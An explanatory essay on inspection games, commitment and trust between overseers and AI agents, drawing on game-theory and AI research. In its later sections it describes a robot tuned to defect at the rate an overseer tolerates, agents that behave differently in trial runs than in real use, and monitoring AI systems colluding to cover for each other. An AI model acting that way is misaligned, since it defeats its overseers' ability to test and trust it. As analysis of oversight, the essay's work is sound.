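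Analysts in Becker's tradition took the chance of arrest as given and asked how a criminal would respond to it. But the police respond to criminals too. Tsebelis argued in 1989 that economists were mistaking an opponent's mixed strategy for a mere probability. Later work, such as *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), makes the chance of arrest an outcome of the game. In that paper's model, an officer divides a budget between patrolling and investigating, and thieves and officers both randomise where they go.

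The conclusion about penalties was disputed more than the complaint. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, found that the conclusion holds in some games and not in others, depending on how the players are linked. Munich's fines are a simple example of a link that makes it fail.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) named the claim the Payoff Irrelevance Proposition and set out its limits in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*. The proposition fails if the policy-maker moves first. When both sides move at once, it holds only if they choose among a few separate actions and the change in payoffs is small enough.

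A change in the penalty is too large for Tsebelis's result to apply if it moves the players from one kind of equilibrium to another. Suppose that the inspector in the worked example has staff to check only 15% of occasions. With a penalty of 8, a violation still gains the agent 0.5 on average, so the agent violates every time and the inspector checks as much as it can. With a penalty of 16, a 15% chance of inspection is more than enough to deter the agent, so the mixed equilibrium returns and the violation rate falls from 100% to 5%. Raising the penalty further does not lower the violation rate any more. Tsebelis's result is therefore compatible with penalties having already prevented many violations.

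The other limit is that the example assumes each inspection costs 1, however many there are. Inspectors usually start with the easy cases, so further inspections cost more. Suppose the cost of one more inspection rises in proportion to the audit probability, reaching 1 when the probability is 20%. With a penalty of 8, the equilibrium is the same as before. With a penalty of 16, the audit probability again drops to 11%, but one more inspection now costs only 0.56, so a violation rate of 2.8% is enough to justify inspecting. The heavier penalty therefore cuts violations by almost half, and it does so by lowering the inspector's costs, as the theory requires.

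Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied with two richer models. Each side is unsure about the other in the first model and has more than two possible actions in the second. Both models gave the original result, that penalties at equilibrium change what the police do but not how much crime there is. The result therefore does not depend on the simple two-by-two game, though the exceptions to it still stand.

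The claim that survives is narrower than the title of the 1990 article. An inspector who can cut back on inspections when violations become rare will tend to do so, which undoes some or all of a penalty's deterrent effect. How much depends on the inspector's costs, any ceiling on its effort, and whether it is free to cut back at all. Inspectors also take time to adjust. A tax office with a fixed annual budget may keep auditing at the old rate for a year or more after a penalty rises, and taxpayers who know this have a stronger reason to comply in the meantime.

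### What the agent earns by mixing

In equilibrium, the audit probability is 20%, so a violation brings the agent 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0 on average, the same as complying. The inspector loses an average of 1 per occasion from inspections and harm combined. An agent that always complied would do no worse, so it is odd to say that the agent gains from being unpredictable.

It is also unclear why an indifferent agent would violate exactly 5% of the time, but one answer is that no single agent has to. Rasmusen (1992), in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky*, stresses that a mixed equilibrium does not require randomising, only actions that *seem* random to the other side. For example, an American football captain might choose his plays by whether the seconds left on the clock are odd or even, which would seem random to a defence that has not noticed the rule.

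Rasmusen describes a football game in which the offence passes or runs and the defence prepares for one or the other. In equilibrium the offence passes 4/15 of the time. Rasmusen then supposes that the offence's captain grows jealous of the receivers, who get the crowd's attention when he passes, so that every pass now lowers his payoff. As in Tsebelis's result, he still passes 4/15 of the time, but the defence, knowing how he feels, prepares for a run two-thirds of the time instead of three-fifths.

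Next Rasmusen lets the defence be unsure whether the captain is jealous, with even odds either way. The jealous captain never passes, and the other one passes 8/15 of the time. The defence can go only by the average, which is still 4/15, but the captain's feelings now make a large difference to what he does. The economist John Harsanyi had extended this idea in 1973. If there are many types of player who differ slightly in ways only they can see, practically all of them can follow pure strategies while their opponents see what looks like chance.

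In the inspection game, a violation rate of 5% might therefore mean that every agent violates 5% of the time, or that 5% of agents, who have slightly more to gain than the rest, violate every time. The inspector's incentives set the overall rate in either case, but in the second case an inspector who learned to recognise those agents could catch every violation.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, gave an older answer, that players randomise to conceal what they are about to do. But at equilibrium, concealment seems to gain them nothing. As long as the inspector keeps inspecting 20% of the time, the agent could announce its plans and still have an expected payoff of 0.

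In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Reny and Robson (2004) deal with this using a model in which each player privately thinks there is some chance that the opponent has found out the player's mixed strategy and will respond to it.

Suppose the agent in the worked example thinks there is a 10% chance that the inspector has found out its violation rate. If the inspector hasn't, it audits 20% of the time, and the agent's violation rate doesn't affect its average payoff. If the inspector has, it will always inspect when the rate is above 5%, and the agent will lose 8 per violation. It won't inspect when the rate is just below 5%, and the agent will gain 2 per violation. Overall, an agent that always violates loses 0.8 on average, and one that never violates averages 0. The agent does best by violating at random just under 5% of the time, for an average gain of about 0.01.

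The small chance of being found out breaks the tie at almost exactly the equilibrium rate. Reny and Robson prove a similar result for two-person games in general. With rare exceptions, an equilibrium can be approximated by one in which almost every type of player strictly prefers its own strategy. They interpret the equilibrium mix as partly the player's deliberate randomising and partly the opponent's uncertainty about how the player will randomise. The deliberate part is always present when best responses run in a cycle, as they do between inspector and agent.

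This explains why the agent mixes, but the agent gains little by mixing. In the example, it gains a hundredth of a unit and risks losing 8 on any violation. An agent with even a slight preference for avoiding that risk would comply.

### Binding oneself in advance

Both players can do better than they do in equilibrium if they can commit, which means binding themselves in advance to a strategy the other side knows. Game theorists also call this leadership.

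Suppose the inspector commits to checking slightly more than 20% of occasions, chosen at random. A violation now loses the agent a little on average, so the agent always complies. The inspector loses about 0.2 per occasion to checking and suffers no harm from violations, whereas in equilibrium it lost 1 per occasion. It checks hardly more often than before, so the improvement comes entirely from the agent's compliance. The agent has no reason to object, since on average it gained nothing from violating in equilibrium.

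The inspector has to be bound to the arrangement, because once the agent complies, every inspection wastes money, and an inspector free to choose would stop. The agent would foresee this, and the players would be back at 20% and 5%. Michael Maschler analysed this kind of commitment for arms control in 1966. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes the inspector as handing the decision to a "roulette wheel" or other device whose odds the agent can verify.

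Strictly, the inspector does not need to go above 20%. At exactly 20% the agent is indifferent between complying and violating, but if it sometimes violated, the inspector could stop this by moving to 20.1%, a negligible increase. Von Stengel shows that, in the only equilibrium of the leadership game that takes this into account, the agent complies at exactly 20%.

Commitment also changes the argument about penalties, which is Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's first objection. Raising the penalty to 16 means a committed inspector needs to check only 11% of occasions, which lowers its costs from 0.2 to 0.11, with no violations at either penalty. Becker's advice to combine high penalties with few checks is therefore sound for an inspector who can commit to a checking rate, but Tsebelis's warning applies to one who can't.

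Real inspections also make mistakes, and Avenhaus applies the same idea to a test that sometimes raises a false alarm. A more sensitive test misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, which harm both sides. If the inspector can only choose whether to run a test of fixed sensitivity, full compliance is not an equilibrium. If the inspector always runs the test and credibly announces its sensitivity in advance, the agent complies above a certain threshold, and the inspector does best to set the sensitivity at that threshold. The test then continues to raise occasional false alarms about an agent that has done nothing wrong. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, also assume that the inspector tells the agent its procedures beforehand, and find that under reasonable assumptions the agent behaves legally.

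Avenhaus reports that arms control officials often complain when theorists assume that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. He answers that nobody can show that compliance is an equilibrium without working out what would happen if a state deviated from it.

The agent can also gain from commitment. Suppose it commits to violating at random on just under 5% of occasions, and the inspector knows this. The expected harm from not inspecting is just under 1, which is less than the cost of an inspection, so the inspector never inspects. The agent gains 2 from each violation, or about 0.1 per occasion, and the inspector loses about 1 per occasion, as it did in equilibrium.

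| | Audit probability | Violation rate | Agent's average payoff | Inspector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is bound | 20% | 5% | 0 | −1 |
| Inspector is bound | just over 20% | 0% | 0 | about −0.2 |
| Agent is bound | 0% | just under 5% | about 0.1 | about −1 |

An agent in this position wants the inspector to know its violation rate, because an inspector that mistakenly put the rate at 6% would inspect every time. The agent does need to hide when it will commit each violation. An inspector who could foresee each one would inspect only then, spending 0.05 on average, and the agent would lose 8 on every violation.

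Such a commitment is harder for the agent to make than for the inspector. Von Stengel points out that someone with a duty to obey the rules cannot openly declare an intention to break them. The agent also has a stronger temptation to break its commitment, because once the inspector has stopped coming, the agent could gain 2 on every occasion by violating all the time. An inspector who suspected this would not stay away because of a promise alone. It would need an independent way to learn the violation rate and notice if it rose.

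### Inspections spread over time

The games so far cover a single occasion, and only cost limits the number of inspections. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, asked how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections when there is a longer series of things to inspect. These might be products coming off an assembly line under a treaty that limits arms production, or earth tremors that might be nuclear tests.

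In Dresher's game the agent intends to violate at most once. It sees every inspection, so it always knows how many are left. The inspector scores +1 for a caught violation, −1 for an uncaught one and 0 if there is none, and the agent scores the reverse. Von Stengel solves such games by working backwards, treating each period as a two-by-two game whose payoffs include the values of the shorter games that can follow it.

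In a game with two periods and one inspection, the inspector can inspect in the first period or wait. If it inspects and the agent has violated, the inspector scores +1. If it inspects and the agent has complied, no inspections remain, so the agent violates safely in the second period and the inspector scores −1. If the inspector waits and the agent violates in the first period, the violation goes undetected and the inspector again scores −1. If the inspector waits and the agent complies, the inspector can be sure of checking the second period, so the agent complies again and the score is 0.

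Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects in the first period. The inspector's average score is −p if the agent complies in that period and p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, if the agent violates. These are equal when p is 1/3. Let q be the probability that the agent violates in the first period. The inspector then scores 2q − 1 on average by inspecting and −q by holding back, and these are equal when q is also 1/3. The value of the game is −1/3 to the inspector and +1/3 to the agent.

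In one game out of nine, the agent violates in the first period and the inspector inspects and catches it. In four out of nine, the agent violates without being caught. In half of these the inspector chose not to inspect, and in the other half it had already used its only inspection. In the remaining four, the agent does not violate.

Unlike in the single-occasion game, the agent profits here by being unpredictable. If the inspector knew that the agent would violate at once, it would inspect at once. If it knew that the agent would wait, it would wait too, and the agent would get 0. Randomising is worth 1/3 to the agent because the inspector has fewer inspections than periods and cannot make every violation unprofitable on average.

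The agent's advantage grows as inspections become scarcer. With three periods and one inspection, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4, the agent violates in it with the same probability, and the agent's expected gain is 1/2. With ten periods and one inspection, the expected gain is 9/11, or about 0.82, by von Stengel's formula. With five inspections over the same ten periods, it falls to about 0.20.

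An inspector with a single inspection should not spread it quite evenly. Its best schedule gives every period the same chance except the last, which gets double. With three periods, the chances are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Each visit tells the agent that the coast is clear from then on, so the inspector has a reason to save its inspection for the end. (Avenhaus and Krieger treat separately the case in which the agent cannot see the inspections, as with some remote surveillance.)

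Von Stengel extends the game to agents that may violate several times, with a different reward each time. A state diverting nuclear material, for instance, may gain most from the theft that completes a bomb. Von Stengel proves that the inspector's best schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections remain if and only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the agent stood to gain from it. The inspector then doesn't need to know how many violations the agent has already committed, which it usually can't observe because it learns nothing about the periods it skips.

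The agent has considerable freedom in how it produces the required violation rate. In a game with three periods, one inspection and up to two violations, it violates in the first period with probability 5/12. If the inspector does not inspect in that period, the agent's overall probability of violating in the second must be 1/3. It can achieve this by violating with probability 4/7 if it complied in the first period and never if it violated, or by violating with probability 4/5 if it violated in the first period and never if it complied. An inspector who cannot see what happened in the first period faces a 1/3 chance of a violation either way, but the two strategies would look very different to someone reading the full record afterwards.

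Dresher's scoring counts a caught violation as a success for the inspector. Maschler thought this wrong for treaties, where a caught violation means that the inspection regime has failed to deter. If the inspector instead loses half as much from a caught violation as from an uncaught one, and the agent's payoffs stay the same, the inspector in the game with two periods and one inspection still inspects in the first period with probability 1/3. The agent's probability of violating in that period doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, because a catch is worth less to the inspector and must be more likely to make using the only inspection worthwhile. The inspector's expected loss is 2/3.

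If this inspector commits to the same schedule, its loss falls by half, to 1/3. The agent now complies while an inspection remains and violates once the inspector has used it, which happens one time in three. The inspector never catches the agent, which still gains 1/3 on average. But the agent no longer needs to be unpredictable, because it only has to count the visits.

As a possible remedy, von Stengel mentions a treaty that sets an overall frequency of inspections, with a public randomising device, instead of a fixed number. In the two-period game the agent stands to gain 1 or lose 1, so an audit probability just over 50% in each period would deter it throughout. This requires slightly more than one inspection on average, about the same as before. The inspector would have to make two visits about a quarter of the time and none about a quarter of the time, and the agent could no longer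 infer anything from a first visit about whether there would be a second.

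## The case that agents often gain more from being predictable

In an inspection game, the inspector decides when to inspect but cannot get rid of the agent. A lender, an employer or a company choosing software can refuse to deal with an agent at all, and then the agent earns nothing, however unpredictable it is. An agent that can be refused in this way gains when the other side can predict its behaviour and approves of what it predicts.

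AI systems may be better able than people to show that they will behave predictably, because they can offer copies of themselves for testing as well as promise to behave well. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of how such agents might change economics, notes that they can commit and coordinate in ways that humans cannot.

### The trust game

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study an owner, Bob, whose robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. The robot can use the money to make a profit of $40,000. If it cooperates, Alice and Bob split the profit. If it defects, it keeps Alice's money for Bob. Alice can also walk out, which leaves both with nothing. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

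| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | Alice 20, Bob 20 | Alice −100, Bob 100 |
| Alice walks out | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

The robot is the agent, Alice is its overseer, and defecting is the violation. Bob makes the strategic choice when he decides which robot to send.

If Alice trusts the robot, Bob earns more when it defects, so Alice correctly expects it to defect and walks out. This is the only equilibrium outcome, and each of them misses a gain of 20. Bob would like to send a robot that cooperates, but he cannot show Alice that he has done so.

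Suppose Alice can now pay $2,000 to simulate the robot before she decides. What she learns depends on whether the robot has private randomness. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by drawing each move at random. If Alice's simulation reproduces the draw, she learns the exact move and wins every game. If it doesn't, she learns only that each move has a probability of one third, which doesn't help her choose her own.

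### When simulation reveals the exact action

Ideally, Bob would always send a cooperative robot and Alice would always check it, for payoffs of 18 and 20. As in an inspection game, this arrangement is unstable because Alice would be tempted to save the $2,000 by not checking.

The players can instead settle into a mixed equilibrium. If a share d of the robots Bob sends are defectors, Alice gets 20(1 − d) − 100d on average by trusting blindly and 20(1 − d) − 2 by simulating, which lets her avoid the defectors. These are equal when d is 2%. Bob gets 20 from a cooperative robot whatever Alice does, and 100 from a defecting one only if she trusts it blindly, so he is indifferent between the two when she trusts blindly 20% of the time and simulates the other 80%. On average, Alice gets 17.6 and Bob gets 20.

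The overseer's costs again determine how often the agent breaks the rules. If simulation cost $1,000, the share of defecting robots would fall to 1%, but Alice would still simulate 80% of the time. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) prove in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that this pattern is general. Except at a limited number of breakpoints, changing the cost of simulation changes the simulated player's behaviour but not the simulator's.

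They also prove that cheap simulation of this kind can make both sides better off in any game where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player, but it doesn't guarantee this. If Alice expects almost every robot to defect, she won't pay to check one, and Bob then has no reason to send a better one. So the game still has an equilibrium in which she walks out, as well as the cooperative one.

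### How private randomness undoes trust

If the robot has private randomness, simulation reveals only its cooperation rate, q. Alice's average payoff from trusting it is 20q − 100(1 − q), or 120q − 100. Bob's is 20q + 100(1 − q), or 100 − 80q, so he gains from every reduction in q as long as Alice still lends.

If Bob replaces a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, Alice will still expect to make 18.8 from lending, so she won't walk out over the 1% risk. Bob can lower the rate to 102/120, or 85%, where her expected gain of 2 just covers the cost of the simulation. He can go lower still, because Alice has already paid for the simulation when she decides whether to lend. She will lend as long as she doesn't expect to lose money on the loan itself, which is true down to a rate of 100/120, or about 83%. At that rate, Bob would make 33.3 and Alice would make nothing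 from the loan.

Alice can foresee that a simulation will show her either a robot at 83%, which is worth nothing to her, or a worse one that she will refuse. Either way she would waste $2,000, so she doesn't simulate. Without simulation, Bob's best robot is one that always defects, so Alice walks out.

Bob cannot solve this problem by sometimes sending more cooperative robots. Any robot that cooperates more than 83% of the time earns him less than the 83% robot whenever Alice lends, whether or not she has checked it, so he would always want to swap it for the 83% robot.

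A private coin protected the smuggler in the smuggling game, but here it deprives Bob of the 20 he could have earned with a robot whose every action Alice could foresee. Alice knows the exact violation rate, but Bob sets it at the level where knowing it doesn't benefit her.

### How partial trust restores cooperation

Kovařík and colleagues then let Alice trust the robot partially, in a way the robot cannot detect. She might register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. Under partial trust, a cooperative robot earns 10 for each of them, and a defecting one takes only 25 from Alice and gives it to Bob.

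With partial trust, Alice's average payoff is 10q − 25(1 − q), or 35q − 25. With full trust, it is still 120q − 100. Alice therefore prefers full trust only if the robot's cooperation rate is above 75/85, or about 88%. If the rate drops below that, she switches to partial trust, and Bob's average payoff falls from 29.4 to about 11.8. He could then lower the rate to 25/35, or about 71%, before she walked out, but this would raise his payoff to only 14.3, so he does best to stop at 88%.

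At that rate, lending is worth 5.9 to Alice, so a simulation can pay for itself. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates 31% of the time, fully trusting the better robot and refusing the other, and otherwise gives partial trust without checking. Private randomness still makes both of them worse off than exact-action simulation would, as the average payoffs in the cooperative equilibria show:

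| What simulation reveals | Trust or walk out | Partial trust also possible |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | Alice 17.6, Bob 20 | Alice 17.6, Bob 20 |
| Only the probabilities | no cooperation: 0, 0 | Alice 3.4, Bob 17.2 |

Partial trust works because it gives Alice a better alternative than walking out, and Bob has to leave her at least as much as that alternative is worth. But it must reduce her possible loss by a larger proportion than her profit. Here it cuts the loss by three-quarters and the profit by half. If she lent half the money instead, both would halve, and partial trust would become worthless at the same 83% rate as full trust. Bob could then go down to that rate again, and cooperation would collapse.

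### Where simulation helps and where it doesn't

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulating only the agent's probabilities never makes both sides better off when the agent acts after seeing the overseer's choice. If Bob's robot could tell full trust from partial trust, Bob could build it to defect whenever Alice trusted it partially and to cooperate 83% of the time when she trusted it fully. Partial trust would then be worthless to Alice, and she would be back in the original game. So Bob can gain from being readable only if his robot can't see how much Alice trusts it.

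They find that simulation does help in a broad class of games where trust can be partial. This holds if some level of partial trust offers more gain per dollar at risk than full trust does, and if the agent's side values full trust highly enough.

Simulation can also help when the players need to coordinate as well as trust each other. In one example, Alice and the robot must choose the same one of two projects. If their choices differ, both get 0, and either can opt out at the start for a payoff of 1. If they choose the same project, they play a trust game in which Alice can still walk away with 9 or 10, depending on the project. Without simulation, both opt out. When Alice can simulate the robot, Bob still lowers its cooperation rate until she gains no more from trusting it than from walking away, but 9 or 10 is far better than 1. She pays for the simulation to learn which project the robot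 will choose.

Some privacy can help cooperation too. In an example from the 2023 paper, Alice and Bob could start a business that earns them 100 each. Bob would then protect his share with a four-letter password, which Alice could try to guess. With 456,976 possible passwords and jail for a wrong guess, she wouldn't try. But if she could simulate his exact choice, she would learn the password and steal the money. Expecting this, Bob would refuse to start the business. He wants Alice to be able to predict whether he will cooperate without learning his password, which is possible if the simulation reveals only probabilities and he generates the password randomly.

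Kovařík and colleagues prove that telling which games simulation will improve is NP-hard in general, so there is no known way to do it quickly in every case. In zero-sum games, however, simulation can never benefit the simulated player, as Kovařík and colleagues showed in 2023. No deal could benefit both the guard and the smuggler, so the smuggler gains nothing by being predictable.

### The value of being legible

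An agent's designer can often influence how easy the agent is to simulate. Kovařík and colleagues note that if Bob were Alice's outright adversary, he might withhold the robot's details or make its design hard to analyse. If he wanted her trust, he might make the robot easier to understand or pay part of the cost of checking it. They doubt that he could reduce her cost to zero, because she would always be tempted to save effort by checking less carefully.

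An overseer can have reason to trust an agent less when its design is obscure without having evidence that the agent will defect, because the designer may be keeping the details private to protect trade secrets.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a tournament that suggests what an agent can gain from being legible. Glass wrote nine strategies as short documents that all players could read. In each round, one player, the dictator, either split a sum of 60 equally with another player or kept it all. A language model made the decision by applying the dictator's document to the other player's. The highest-scoring strategy shared with exactly those that would share with it. The strategy that always kept the money came last, and only the strategy that always shared would share with it.

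Glass calls a strategy legible if those who read it classify its behaviour correctly. In this tournament, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, so being misread as selfish by one dictator was about five times as costly as sharing once with a player who didn't deserve it. The factor of five comes from assuming that each extra dollar is worth less to a player than the one before. If every dollar counted equally, the two mistakes would cost the same. The ranking is also specific to these nine strategies, most of which were designed to reward cooperators.

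*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) varies how much players can read of each other's code. Their programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One program cooperates only if it can prove from the other's code that the other will cooperate. It finds this proof when it plays a copy of itself, so both cooperate. If either player switched to a program that defects, the other's program would defect too, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

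The researchers then gave eight programs only partial information about their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that this information removed. In one set of runs, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that reading its opponent's code would lead it to cooperate. With transparency at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required complete certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate. If real agents behaved the same way, an agent that became slightly less transparent might lose all its partners at once, but a sharp threshold among eight simple programs is weak evidence that one exists elsewhere.

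Duclaux and colleagues present this cooperation as a danger. They are concerned with two AI systems that are supposed to check each other but cooperate by covering for each other. If the systems can read each other and their overseer can read neither, they may gain at the overseer's expense. The argument for predictability therefore shows that an agent gains from being readable by whoever can refuse to deal with it, which may not be the party it can harm.

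Code can also be readable and still be deceptive. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs that could read each other's code, and some of the strategies were cooperative while others were deceptive.

### What if the simulation is imperfect?

In both simulation papers, Alice's simulation is perfectly accurate. The 2023 paper lists several ways this could fail. Bob might show Alice the wrong code or change the code afterwards, or the robot might be able to tell a simulation from a real loan. In any of these cases, a good result no longer shows that the real robot will cooperate. If Alice knows this, a trustworthy robot also loses, because it can no longer prove that it is trustworthy. An honest Bob therefore has his own reason to want a simulation that nobody can cheat.

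Even an accurate simulation may not reveal the robot's probabilities, because an overseer can often only run an agent and see what it does. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes a financial agent that gets a payoff of 1 for investing a user's money, 3 for stealing it, and 0 if the user catches it stealing in a single trial run. If the agent cannot tell the trial from real use, it does best by stealing with probability 1/4, which gives an average payoff of 9/8, compared with 1 if it always invests.

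This agent gains from private randomness, but only slightly, and only if the user employs every agent that passes. A user who realized that the agents that pass would steal in one in four of their real decisions might not employ any of them. The user could also run more trials. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), this both weeds out misaligned agents and gives those that remain a reason to behave.

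With the payoffs above, simulation that reveals Bob's exact action can support cooperation until it costs Alice about $16,700. If she learns only the probabilities of his actions and can offer partial trust, the limit is about $4,800. Above these limits, she does better by walking out. An agent with private randomness therefore needs to be much cheaper to check, and Bob may have to contribute to the cost.

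Commitment, which helps inspectors, can also have some of the same effects as partial trust. If Alice could commit to simulating every robot and refusing any that cooperates less than 95% of the time, Bob would do best to send one that cooperates exactly 95% of the time. He would then get 24 on average, and Alice would get 12 after paying for the simulation.

### Who controls the randomness?

Private randomness causes trouble only because Bob controls the robot's cooperation rate and Alice cannot predict the draw. If she supplied the random numbers, or if Bob gave her the seed for the robot's generator before she ran the simulation, she could reproduce the draw and learn exactly what the robot would do. They would then be back in the first row of the table, where both do better. Bob therefore has a reason to give up his private source of randomness, as long as Alice can confirm that the robot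 has no other.

That may be difficult to confirm. An AI system that works in the world receives messages, data and interruptions that no simulation will reproduce exactly. If its choice to cooperate depends on any of these, Alice can predict it no better than a coin toss, even if Bob never intended the robot to be random. The loss of trust, and of the loan, would be the same as if he had made it random on purpose.

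## The case that unpredictability needs no strategy

Like Bob's robot, other agents can be hard to predict without anyone intending it. An agent may be more capable than its overseer, behave noisily, or respond to circumstances the overseer cannot see. An overseer who mistakes any of these for strategy will look for a motive that isn't there. A biologist might make a similar mistake by interpreting the sea bream's two favourite escape angles as concealment, when the shape of the predator's strike largely explains them.

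### An agent more capable than its overseer

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its ultimate goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could predict all of the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, which is by definition smarter than any person.

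Chess makes the argument appealing, because anyone who could always predict the next move of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human, could play as well as Stockfish by making those moves. But *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that it is easy to predict that Stockfish will win.

Yampolskiy's proof concerns specific actions, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict an overall outcome, or do better than chance on the details. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, didn't know which move it would make each turn, but they knew it would try to win. Some writers on AI call this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As a program gets more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its specific actions but surer of their outcome.

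How useful a forecast of the outcome is to an overseer depends on the decision the overseer faces. A weak player who expects to lose to Stockfish can decline the game, but that knowledge won't help them block an attack. Similarly, a company deciding whether to release an AI system can use a forecast of outcomes, while a guard choosing where to stand needs to know the next move. Forecasting the outcome also requires knowing the goal. Everyone knows Stockfish's goal, but Yampolskiy notes that people may know the goal of a real system only vaguely. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that people could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligent systems from the values the systems' creators are likely to give them. That works only if the creators succeed in doing so.

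The weak step in the proof is the inference that anyone who can predict an agent must be as smart as it is. A chess novice can predict Stockfish's moves without understanding them, by running a copy on a laptop with the same settings. Yampolskiy could answer that the novice and the laptop together are as smart as Stockfish. The proof would then hold, but it would not rule out prediction by an overseer who can run a copy of the agent.

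The proof rules out predicting *all* of a smarter system's decisions, but an overseer rarely needs to do that and may still be able to predict the few that matter. Even a beginner can predict that the chess engine Stockfish will usually recapture when queens are traded.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* restates the argument as a matter of degree. More intelligent agents have better internal models of the world, and predicting their actions requires accounting for what those models contain. An observer with a worse model will therefore predict less well as the agent improves, and will eventually fail. The essay finds it implausible that the observer could compensate with a simpler or faster method, because the pressures that make agents intelligent also make them fast and efficient. But an observer whose model is worse overall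 can still have a better model of the specific behavior it needs to predict. A tax inspector may understand a business less well than its owner does and still know which expenses owners tend to inflate.

According to *AI and World Models* (2026), large neural networks are so complex that the only way to predict what one will do with a given input is to run it on that input. An overseer who has the exact input can therefore run a copy to check a particular action before it happens. But the overseer can't be certain from the result what the system would do with a slightly different input, and so can't certify it for inputs it has yet to receive. Rougher forecasts may still be possible. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable in broad outline even though there is no shortcut to their exact behaviour. An overseer might similarly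 forecast an agent's violation rate without being able to predict any one violation.

### Noise

Running a copy also works only if the copy does what the original does, and AI agents often behave differently when they repeat a task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. The researchers set the temperature to zero except in models that reason at length before answering, which do not offer this setting. A temperature of zero removes the deliberate randomness in choosing each word. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding in the arithmetic, which can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

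Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a task. Nobody in these tests was using forecasts against the agents, and the agents gained nothing from being inconsistent. Yet an overseer trying to reproduce a run exactly would face much the same difficulty as Alice does with a robot that has private randomness.

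Engineers also add randomness on purpose, for reasons unrelated to being watched. *Why Be Random?* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go at championship level and randomises which moves it explores while deciding what to play.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error is inconsistent. They split error into bias, which is the error in a model's average answer, and variance, which is the scatter of its answers around that average:

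error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a model repeatedly attempts a programming task and fails a certain test with probability q. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the average squared error is q. The average result is off by q, so bias² is q² and the variance is q − q². Dividing the variance by the average squared error gives an error-incoherence of 1 − q. A model that always fails scores 0%, one that fails half the time scores 50%, and one that fails 5% of the time scores 95%.

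The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, generally with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. The researchers used the squared-error calculation for software and a related one for multiple choice.

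In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since models reason for longer on harder questions, the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. However, telling the models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, so length may not be the cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while longer arguments can support more. Answers would then scatter more after long reasoning because of the questions, whichever model was answering.

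The effect of model size is less clear. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were, if anything, less consistent, but that trend was noisy. In small networks trained to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

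Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. RobertM also argued that the measure is a weak indicator of danger, because a model that almost never errs can score very high. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent and present the result on longer reasoning as their most robust. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, still defends the narrower claim that making models more intelligent does not reliably make their errors consistent.

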